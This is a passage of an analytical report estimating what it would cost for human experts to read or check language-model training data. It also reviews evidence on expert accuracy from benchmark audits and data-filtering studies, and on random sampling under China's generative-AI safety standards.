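Aczel and colleagues also estimated how much peer review the world's journals receive in a year. Their database lists about 4.7 million articles published in 2020. They assumed that journals accept 55 percent of the manuscripts they send to referees, that an accepted manuscript gets three reviews over two rounds, and that a rejected one gets two reviews. That makes 21.8 million reviews, or 131 million hours at six hours each. Reading DeepSeek's corpus once would therefore take as long as 13 years of the world's journal reviewing. Aczel and colleagues think their total is too low, partly because the database leaves out some journals, but even if the true total were twice as high, reading the corpus would take as long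 as more than six years of reviewing.

The average reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year, so about 4.6 million people must have reviewed papers. To read the corpus in a year, each of them would have to read for 365 hours, or about nine working weeks. Alternatively, 950,000 people could read full-time for a year. Even that is optimistic, because people in reading experiments keep up their speed for minutes, and nobody can read web pages attentively at that speed all day for months.

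### At a referee's pace

A referee also checks the reasoning, looks things up and writes a report. Reading a 5,000-word paper takes 21 minutes, so a referee who spends six hours on one takes 17 times as long. The corpus is as long as 4.8 billion such papers, so reviewing it all once at that rate would take 28.8 billion hours and cost $2 trillion.

That total depends on paper length and review time, and both are uncertain. If papers average 8,000 words, reviewers cover more text in six hours and the cost falls to $1.2 trillion. The six-hour figure comes from a 2009 survey in which reviewers reported their own time. Two other surveys that Aczel and colleagues cite found a median of five hours and an average of 8.5, which would put the cost between $1.7 trillion and $2.8 trillion.

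Much of the web doesn't need a referee's level of scrutiny. Referees spend part of their six hours on methods and statistics, which a recipe or a football report doesn't have. At a referee's pace, the paracetamol page would take 22 minutes and cost $25, enough time to look up the drug and check everything else on the page. A sensible reviewer would work near reading speed on fiction and opinion and near a referee's pace on medicine and law, so a full review would probably cost between $116 billion and $2 trillion.

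### How the total moves

The baseline is a single reading at 238 words a minute and $69.25 an hour. Each row below changes one thing about it, except the last, which changes both the pace and the purpose.

| Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1.68 billion | $116 billion |
| Slower readers (175 words a minute) | 2.29 billion | $158 billion |
| Faster readers (300 words a minute) | 1.33 billion | $92 billion |
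| Chinese academic pay ($33.26 an hour) | 1.68 billion | $56 billion |
| Specialists at $100 an hour | 1.68 billion | $168 billion |
| Two reviewers for every text | 3.36 billion | $233 billion |
| Each text appears four times in the total | 0.42 billion | $29 billion |
| A fifth of the corpus is code that takes five times as long | 3.03 billion | $209 billion |
| One review at a referee's pace | 28.8 billion | $2 trillion |

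Brysbaert found that most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so choosing faster readers would save little time. Skimming would save more, but a reviewer who skims is likely to overlook a misplaced zero.

Repeating text in training could save more. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. If DeepSeek had trained on all its text four times, reading the distinct text once would cost $29 billion. The real saving is probably smaller, because a developer has little reason to repeat any but its best sources.

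Code, however, raises the total, because a programmer reading at 238 words a minute can't tell whether a program works and would have to run much of the code. The table's figures for code are guesses, chosen to show that even a modest share of material that is slow to review can nearly double the cost.

The same content takes about as long to read in other languages, because Brysbaert found that reading speed in a language depends mainly on how many words it needs to convey the same message. Finding qualified readers is harder. If 0.1 percent of the corpus were in Twi, about 950 people would need a year to read it, and they would have to include pharmacists, lawyers and engineers who read Twi well. Higher pay would attract some of the few who exist, but training more would take years.

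Changes can also compound. Chinese academic pay and fourfold repetition together lower the cost of a reading to $14 billion, while two reviewers working at a referee's pace for $100 an hour raise it to $5.8 trillion.

Experts in 2030 will presumably read no faster than experts today. Aczel and colleagues describe peer review as a case of "cost disease", which affects work that takes as many hours as it ever did while technology makes other things cheaper. Live classical music is the standard example. As computing gets cheaper, human review will become relatively more expensive.

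Developers could at least avoid paying for the same reading twice. They draw on much the same web, so a page checked for one model would not need checking again for the next. Ten developers who shared a single reading would pay under $12 billion each. Journals waste a lot of effort on repeat reviews, as Aczel and colleagues point out, because a manuscript that one journal rejects often goes to new referees at another. But sharing would require developers to agree on a common pool of pages, and most of them won't even publish a list of the websites they use.

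### What it would cost to write the corpus

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. To keep the estimate low, it assumes that the writers type 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. Even so, the text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3.

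Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers owe payment to the people whose writing they have used, mostly for free. They don't suggest that anyone rewrite the web. They compared the cost of the data with annual revenue at ten organisations. At eight, the cost was more than a tenth of revenue, and at three of those it exceeded revenue. Since most developers could not pay such sums up front, they suggest royalties, along with research into models that learn from less text.

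They also consider the objection that people learn from what they read without owing the author anything. A programmer who wins a promotion thanks to a blog post, for example, does not have to share the raise with the blogger. Another objection is that if payment were compulsory, only the richest companies could train large models. The cost estimate shows how much money depends on whether a language model is enough like the programmer for the comparison to hold, but it can't answer that question.

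On Kandpal and Raffel's assumptions, writing DeepSeek-V4's 24 trillion words of training text would cost $51 billion, less than half of what academics would charge to read them. Reading costs more only because the academics earn 18 times as much as the hypothetical writers. At equal pay, reading would cost about an eighth as much as writing.

Good writing is also far more expensive than these assumptions allow, as Kandpal and Raffel admit. Their method values the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing it. Academics could read the whole encyclopaedia for about $194,000, or 0.6 percent of what the publisher spent. Refereeing it like a journal paper would cost $3.3 million, or about 10 percent. The 15th edition came out in 1974, so both percentages would be lower if the publisher's spending were adjusted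 for inflation.

Careful review therefore adds only modestly to the cost of text that experts were paid to write. It looks ruinously expensive for a web corpus largely because the text itself was almost free. Developers who commission data have already accepted a cost per item high enough to justify checking it, and they commission a great deal of data for post-training.

### What experts charge in 2026

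Several companies now recruit doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers to write training examples and grade models' answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

Those are rates near the top of the market. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compiles adverts from many recruiting platforms. On 4 December 2026 the median rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour. The medians for individual platforms, which include jobs in other countries, were much further apart:

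| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

The gaps partly reflect where the platforms hire, and probably also how qualified applicants must be. Some of the work is already close to data review. Mercor, a recruiting company, offers $80 to $90 an hour in a current advert, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, for a specialist to design and review tests for AI models, including by going through mineral exploration datasets. The advert does not show how many hours of work specialists get, but $100 an hour seems a fair round figure for a qualified one.

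Mercor's accounts give an idea of how much expert time AI companies buy. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from developers of large general-purpose models. 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of the same report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, adds that Mercor pays its contractors about two thirds of its revenue.

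Contractors' two-thirds share of the $614 million is $409 million. At $100 an hour, that pays for 4.1 million hours, enough for experts to read 58 billion words, or 0.24 percent of DeepSeek-V4's corpus. At that rate, Mercor's contractors would need about 200 years to read the rest. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue had grown to an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. If contractors still receive two thirds, they could read the whole corpus once in about 84 years.

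Mercor's chief executive says its network has more than five million experts who are "getting paid to train frontier AI models" (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). If they had shared the first half's $409 million equally, each would have received about $82, less than an hour's pay for most specialists. Most of them must therefore do little or no paid work for Mercor, and the number who are both suitable and available is probably much smaller than five million.

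A developer that hires through such a company also pays for the recruiting. If the company keeps a third of the price, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the developer $150, and reading the corpus once costs $252 billion.

### Data that experts could check in full

Suppose a developer has 100,000 post-training items, each consisting of a question, a model answer and perhaps a marking scheme, and pays a specialist to spend an hour on each:

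100,000 items × 1 hour × $100 = $10 million

That is a year's full-time work for 57 people, or $15 million if the developer hires them through an agency on Mercor's terms. An hour is generous for a short item. If items average 1,000 tokens, or 750 words, reading one takes about three minutes and leaves 57 minutes for checking facts, working through the reasoning and writing corrections. Referees work at roughly this pace. An hour would be plenty for a pharmacist to find a misplaced zero in an answer about paracetamol and check that the answer asks for the child's age and weight.

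The cost is proportional to the number of items and the hours spent on each. At $100 per item, OpenAI could have had experts check the about 13,000 example answers behind InstructGPT for $1.3 million. Checking the 1.5 million examples that DeepSeek used for V3 would cost $150 million at the same rate. If lawyers charged $400 an hour and spent an hour on each item, checking 100,000 legal items would cost $40 million, though few developers need that many.

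Reinforcement learning tasks can take much longer to review. A reviewer has to solve the task and then try to trick the scorer into accepting a wrong answer, which could easily take a day for a long programming task. At ten hours each, reviewing 100,000 tasks would cost $100 million. A model may attempt each task many times and produce far more text than anyone could read, but the number of tasks and scorers to review would still be limited. There can also be too many answers to read when one model writes them to train another, as DeepSeek's specialists did for V4. Experts could review all the tasks, but probably only some of the answers.

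Smaller developers may find even $10 million too much to spend on reviewing 100,000 items. Kandpal and Raffel's ratio for DeepSeek-V3 implies that its final training run cost roughly $4 million, less than half the cost of that review. A team with that budget could still review 10,000 items for $1 million, and might reasonably start with medicine, law and other subjects where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

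### Beside the cost of training

The leading companies rarely publish what a training run costs. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of estimates, but Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in it, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure for the computation used. According to Epoch's estimates, which Poleg follows in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware and energy, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. The estimates exclude salaries. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

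The table below uses $500 million as a round figure for the cost of a leading training run. If the true cost is $1 billion, the figures in the last column halve.

| Work | Cost | Compared with a $500 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the corpus at a referee's pace | $2 trillion | 4,000 times |
| Reading the corpus once | $116 billion | 230 times |
| Writing the corpus at $3.85 an hour | $51 billion | 100 times |
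| Checking 1.5 million post-training items | $150 million | 30 percent |
| Checking 100,000 post-training items | $10 million | 2 percent |

A final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, machine-generated data and other research. Epoch AI also cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. A developer of this size could have experts check several sets of 100,000 items a year without much effect on its budget.

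Reading a whole corpus would be a very large expense even for these companies. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, both to develop and to run its models. Reading the corpus once would cost as much as three years of spending at that rate.

Still, the AI industry does commit sums this large. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that Anthropic has about $448 billion of spending commitments due before the end of 2030. The $116 billion for one reading is about a quarter of that, and Anthropic could conceivably raise it. Finding 950,000 specialists to spend a year reading web pages would be harder, and many of them would have to leave hospitals, courts and universities that need them more.

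## How reliable are expert judgements about training data?

Expert checking of 100,000 post-training items would cost about $10 million, which is worth paying only if the experts are usually right. Specialists can usually judge whether an item is correct, though they make more mistakes than one might expect. There is little evidence so far that they can predict whether training on an item would improve a model.

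The best evidence on correctness comes from benchmarks, the sets of questions and answers used to test models. Benchmarks get more attention than most training data. They are much smaller than training sets, and developers advertise their models' scores on them, so benchmark makers have good reason to check them carefully.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a benchmark that now has 2,500 very hard academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions, and that the best 550 questions earned prizes of $500 or $5,000. The organisers first gave each question to several leading models and kept only those the models got wrong. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 such questions. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees commented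 on each, and in a second round the organisers and reviewers chose which to accept. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, reported that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that FutureHouse examined the 321 text-only questions in these subjects, using an AI agent to search the literature and independent specialists to judge the answers. Research supported about half the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson.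 FutureHouse objected that oganesson, of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms, is probably a solid.

The organisers' selection method made such errors more common. Models rarely give the same wrong answer as a faulty key, so questions with faulty keys nearly always passed the first test. If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed, those 3,500 would make up 27 percent of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. A developer who selects training tasks that current models fail will collect errors in the same way.

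Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper with two audits of 200 questions each. Students solved the questions in full, and the team estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18 percent when several reviewers examined each question and its author could reply. Counting every question that even one reviewer objected to would have raised it to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's figure. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. Phan and colleagues also argue that some answers come from laboratory experience and are hard to find in the literature.

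These are fair points, although the organisers were judging their own work. By their figures, more than a quarter of the questions that a single reviewer would have rejected were acceptable. This matters for the budget because $10 million pays for only one specialist per item. Three would cost $30 million, not including the time needed to settle their disagreements.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole HLE benchmark for the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, several leading models attempted the question, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, could not settle 689, and found that the other 1,143 needed repairs, which two teams of specialists proposed independently.

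The 73 percent figure overstates the share of wrong answers, because many repairs affected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The scores allow a better estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10 points on the full text-only test, so the changed questions must make up about 26 percent of that test. The other six models' results imply shares of 24 to 29 percent. Some of these changes only corrected notation, and the reviewers had seen models' answers before deciding, which may have inflated the gains.

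It can also be hard to distinguish a wrong answer from a vague question. Some AI systems save time by having a small model guess the next few tokens, which a large model then accepts or rejects. One question was how often the large model would accept the guesses if the two models were identical. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because real chips round numbers differently. The repaired answer was "always", which follows from the mathematics. Either could be right, depending on whether the question is about theory or hardware.

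How often experts could reach a verdict depended on the subject. Among questions that failed the first check, they judged 37 percent of mathematics answers and 38 percent of biology and medicine answers to be wrong, and left few undecided. In engineering and the humanities, about three quarters stayed uncertain, partly because Zhai and colleagues did not attempt repairs in fields where they expected no clear verdict. They did attempt repairs in physics, but about two thirds of the answers there stayed uncertain too.

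### Paid specialists and programming tests

David Rein and colleagues paid for more thorough checking when they built GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Question writers earned bonuses when specialists in the same field answered correctly and skilled people from other fields did not. The specialists who checked the questions also earned bonuses for correct answers. Pay averaged roughly $95 an hour.

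Even so, the specialists chose the question writer's answer only 65 percent of the time, or 74 percent after excluding mistakes they recognised once they had read the explanation. The people from other fields chose it 34 percent of the time, not much better than guessing among four options, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Some of the specialists' misses show only that the questions were hard. But a developer who hired clever people from outside the field to check material like this would be wasting money.

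Programming tasks look easier to check because a computer can run the solution. The benchmark SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real software project, then runs tests on the model's fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and selected 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), so at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. In 49 cases, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never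 mentions. In another 26 cases, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

A reviewer who compares such a test with the official solution will see no problem, because they match. To find the fault, the reviewer has to think of a different solution that also works. The second group of engineers had an advantage because models had already produced many alternatives. If developers used these problems for reinforcement learning, the faulty tests would penalise a model for correct repairs. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of the faulty tests and partly because models had been trained on some of the solutions.

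Most training data should be easier to judge than these benchmarks. Two pharmacists would almost certainly agree about the paracetamol page with the misplaced zero, because the correct dose is in any drug reference. Experts would probably disagree more about advanced chemistry problems, which developers increasingly commission for post-training, as they did over Humanity's Last Exam.

### Can people tell which text will help a model?

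Most pretraining text has no answer key, so reviewers have to decide what quality means. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of ways to filter web text, reports a direct test of whether people can recognise text worth training on. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors assessed about 500 random documents, with three people assessing each one. Pairs of raters agreed 71 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. All three raters agreed on 281 documents.

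Five hundred documents are far too few to train a language model, so the researchers tested the raters' judgement indirectly. They trained small models on text chosen by different automatic filters, then checked whether the filters that agreed most with the raters also produced the best models. They measured agreement as the chance that a filter ranked a document the raters had approved above one they had rejected.

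The filter that agreed best with people, at about 82 percent, asked a language model to judge each document. The model trained on its choices scored 28.5 percent across a range of standard tests, while several simpler filters led to scores above 31 percent. The simpler filters that led to the best and worst scores agreed with people equally often, at about 73 percent. Filters that agreed more with people seemed to produce slightly better models on one reasoning test, but they produced worse ones on a reading test, and both relationships were weak.

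In the experiment, the raters' preferences did not identify the better filters, even though the raters were AI researchers and knew more than most people about how language models learn. This does not show that expert selection is useless, because the raters judged pages on every subject, nobody trained a model on text that people had chosen, and the models were tiny.

One likely reason is that a document's value depends on what else is in the corpus. The ten-thousandth clear explanation of photosynthesis adds little, while a clumsy forum post about a rare engine may be the only source on it. A reviewer who sees one page at a time cannot tell which pages are redundant.

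Test scores are also a poor guide to whether training data is correct. Correcting one wrong dose would not measurably change the scores, so a developer who relied on scores alone would have no reason to pay the pharmacist.

Expert approval did not predict usefulness in a more recent study either. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) compares four versions of a corpus. Six subject experts and four language models ranked the versions in the same order, but a system searching the higher-ranked versions did not retrieve correct answers more often. The study tested retrieval, and training on the corpus might have given a different result.

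### What Apple's "quality" experiment measured

Developers now mostly use classifiers where they might once have used raters. A typical classifier learns to tell a small reference set of supposedly good text from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an Apple study originally called "The Data-Quality Illusion", investigated what it selects. An ideal classifier of this kind would score each document as follows:

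score = frequency in reference set ÷ (frequency in reference set + frequency on the web)

If one kind of document makes up 2 in every 1,000 reference texts and 1 in every 1,000 web pages, it scores 0.67. Another kind that makes up 10 in every 1,000 of both scores only 0.5, even though it is five times as common in the reference set as the first. A document therefore scores higher for being unlike the rest of the web as well as for resembling the reference set.

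This explains why stricter filtering generally made small models better at school science questions but, past a certain point, often made them worse at predicting the reference text. At that point, the filter was no longer selecting text that resembled the whole reference set.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select the best fifth of a web corpus as a large "high-quality" set. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1 percent. They then trained a second classifier to recognise similar text, and a model trained on the top 1 percent of that classifier's choices scored 53.8 percent. They suggest that developers could filter more cleverly instead of paying to collect more high-quality data. But a classifier also chose the "high-quality" set, so the experiment does not compare software with experts, and a set checked by specialists might have produced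 a higher or lower score.

The Apple study also proposes a test of whether a scale measures quality. A model trained on text higher on the scale should predict lower text better than a model trained on that lower text itself. A scale based on scrambling the words in some documents mostly passed this test, but the classifier's scores did not, which suggests that they mainly reflect style or subject. Similarly, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewording a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score for educational value.

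Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text. Cortes and Lawrence had similarly found that conference reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than good ones. These findings are encouraging for expert review, provided that reviewers know which text is bad for a model.

### When toxic text helped

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested an approach Rogers had discussed, in which a model learns from offensive text and its offensive output is suppressed later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, which made up as much as 25 percent of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less offensive.

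The table gives toxicity scores for the models' output from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes, to move that activity away from patterns associated with abuse.

| Treatment after pretraining | Filtered web text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
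| Further training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more abusive at first, but less abusive after each of these treatments. Li and colleagues think that a model trained with few examples of abuse represents it with some of the same internal patterns it uses for unrelated ideas, so suppressing the abuse damages other abilities. They think more examples let the model represent abuse more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers detected abuse more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan posts.

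Ten percent worked best for steering, and higher percentages helped less. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan, though weak steering did little damage. The models were very small by current standards, and a single automated service scored their toxicity, so 10 percent may not be right for a large model.

A reviewer who labelled the 4chan posts abusive would have been correct, but deleting them all would have made these models harder to clean up. The result probably doesn't extend to errors such as the misplaced zero, because a wrong dose, unlike abuse, can't be recognised from its wording. A model shown more wrong doses would not learn which ones were wrong unless somebody labelled them.

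### Small sets that experts chose or wrote

The clearest successes for human selection are in post-training. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a model, LIMA, on 1,000 examples. They took about three quarters of these from online forums and guides and wrote the rest themselves. People generally preferred LIMA's answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. AI researchers chose the examples, looking for clear, varied answers in a consistent style, so the result is better evidence for the value of careful selection than for that of specialist knowledge.

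Google's Med-PaLM, first described in 2022, is better evidence for specialists. Karan Singhal and colleagues asked clinicians to write model answers to medical questions and kept about 40 of them to adapt an existing language model. A panel of clinicians rated the adapted model's answers to 140 questions. They judged 92.6 percent of the answers to be in line with scientific consensus, up from 61.9 percent before the adaptation, and the share they thought might lead to harm fell from 29.7 to 5.9 percent. Answers written by clinicians did about as well on both measures.

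Reviewing 40 answers would have cost almost nothing, and the improvement was large. But the study included no comparison with 40 answers by careful writers without medical training, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from medical expertise and how much from showing the model what a good answer looks like. A 2022 model was also easier to improve than a current one would be, because current models have already had a great deal of post-training.

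Developers should compare any selection of examples with a random one of the same size. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* cites a 2025 replication by Xia and colleagues, who tested several automatic ways of choosing post-training data at scale and found that few beat random choice. Developers should test experts' selections the same way, which is cheap for a set of a few thousand examples.

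### What reviewers could certify

A review of training data should state exactly what the reviewers checked. For example, a pharmacist could certify that every children's dose in a medical dataset matches a named drug reference on a given date. Anyone with the same reference could repeat the check. A lawyer could certify that the recorded licences permit commercial use.

Reviewers can also certify that they found no private medical records or instructions for making weapons in the items they read. They have much less basis for predicting how a whole category of unpleasant text will affect a model's behaviour, as the 4chan experiment shows. A claim that a dataset will improve a model should be based on comparing models trained with and without it.

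Reviewers also need a way to say that they don't know. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 unsettled questions with a note on why each was uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it. A developer could leave such questions out of training or pay for a second opinion on the most important ones.

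## Can reviewing a sample stand in for reading the whole corpus?

For about $15,000, reviewers can read enough randomly chosen documents to measure how common a defect is in a corpus of any size, if the defect is fairly common. But the same sample will almost certainly miss a defect that affects only a few hundred documents, and in experiments a few hundred have been enough to damage a model.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

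In acceptance sampling, an inspector picks items at random from a batch, tests them, and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. The US military used it for bullets during the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship and testing none would have risked failures in battle. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, credits Harold Dodge and his colleague Romig with popularising the method. It suits products that testing destroys, and also those that would take too long or cost too much to check in full, as a web corpus would.

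The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a sampling plan by how many items to inspect and how many of those items may be defective before the inspector rejects the batch. With well-chosen numbers, good batches usually pass and bad ones usually fail.

The precision of a sample depends mainly on its size:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of bad items and n is the number inspected. If 4 percent of a corpus is bad, 95 out of 100 random samples of 4,000 documents will give a figure within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula. A correction applies when the sample is a large part of the corpus, but even for a corpus of 40,000 documents it only reduces the margin from 0.61 to 0.58 points. The correction is negligible for a corpus as big as DeepSeek-V4's, whose 32 trillion tokens would make 32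 billion documents of 750 words each. Reviewers have to read four times as many documents to halve the margin.

All of this assumes that every document has the same chance of selection. If a developer picks the sample by hand, the formula doesn't apply.

### China's 4,000-item check

China already applies acceptance sampling to training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. People must check at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and at least 96 percent of those items must be free of 31 listed risks. Software must help check a random tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass. The higher threshold may allow for bad items that software misses.

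A national standard with the same title took effect in November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2025). It keeps these numbers but applies them separately to each type of data, so a company that trains on text, images, audio and video would check 16,000 items by hand. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba helped draft the standard.

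A pass mark of 96 percent allows 160 failures in 4,000. The table shows how often a corpus would pass if the checkers made no mistakes.

| Bad items in the corpus | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

The test separates a corpus with 3 percent bad items from one with 5 percent very well, and it is cheap. The 2024 text does not define how long an item is, but if each is 750 words, reading 4,000 of them would take about 210 hours and cost about $15,000 at the pace and pay assumed earlier.

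However, the standard is lenient. A corpus of 32 billion documents could pass the hand check with more than a billion bad ones, even though companies are supposed to filter illegal and harmful material out of all their training data.

The results also depend heavily on how accurate the checkers are. If they miss a quarter of the bad items, a corpus with 5 percent bad items will seem to have 3.75 percent, and its chance of passing will rise from 0.2 percent to about 81 percent. If they wrongly reject 1 percent of good items, a corpus with 3 percent bad items will pass only a little more than half the time. Reading more items would not correct either mistake, so a company might do better to spend extra money on training its checkers or having two people read each item.

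### Who checks, and for what

Under the 2024 text, a company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, the report needs the signatures of its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part, though one person may sign in two roles. The company submits the report when it registers its service with the regulator.

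This lacks the independence of peer review, and the 2024 text doesn't limit how many samples a company may draw. A corpus with 4.5 percent bad items has a 7 percent chance of passing on a single sample, but about a 50 percent chance of passing at least once in ten. An outside reviewer could prevent repeated attempts by drawing the sample, or by making the company commit to one before anyone reads it.

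The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity, and "false and harmful information".
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as endangering their health, defaming them or invading their privacy.
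- Two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, concern services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information.

A checker who knew the correct dose could fail the paracetamol page with the misplaced zero under several of these headings. But the 2024 text does not require checkers to have medical knowledge, and one looking mainly for political and sexual content would probably pass the page.

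The list also shows that a statistically sound check can enforce any standard, including censorship. For example, an accurate article about a government failure might count as harming the national image.

### Do companies comply?

There is little public evidence on compliance. The 2024 text does not require companies to publish their assessment reports, and the sampling methods in the 2025 standard are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely. China also finalised a companion standard in April 2025. CSET translated a draft of it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*,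 but had not found a public copy of the full final text at the time.

Chinese developers publish few safety results of any kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading companies and found published safety test results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Those results concern how the models behave, and the companies may have run other tests privately.

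Official accounts are more favourable but lack detail. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) cites the internet regulator as saying that the companies behind several major chatbots, including Doubao and Qwen, had "tightened review of training and output content". 王's *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) describes an earlier report in which the regulator said it had taken nine illegal open-source datasets offline, in a campaign that also targeted data poisoning. DeepSeek responded to the campaign by adding software that looks for anomalies during data collection and preparation.

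In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of inspecting registered AI models and services. According to Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, more than 60 percent of the companies inspected had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data. Сизов (2026), in *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту*, adds that one leading developer had failed to oversee the qualifications and training of its outsourced data labellers. The bureau did not name the companies or disclose how many it had inspected.

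The 60 percent figure combines several kinds of fault, so it does not show how many companies would fail the 4,000-item check. But these companies had already registered, and 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026, in Chinese) reports the bureau's warning that registration is "an entry procedure, not proof of safety". The bureau found that most companies focused on preventing bad model output and had little verifiable control over their data. It also warned that if a company can't prove it has carried out a written policy, inspectors may count the policy as evidence of bad management. A reviewer who relies on company reports would need similar proof, such as a record of which items the checkers read and what they decided.

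### Rare defects

The chance that a random sample contains at least one bad document is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of bad documents)ⁿ

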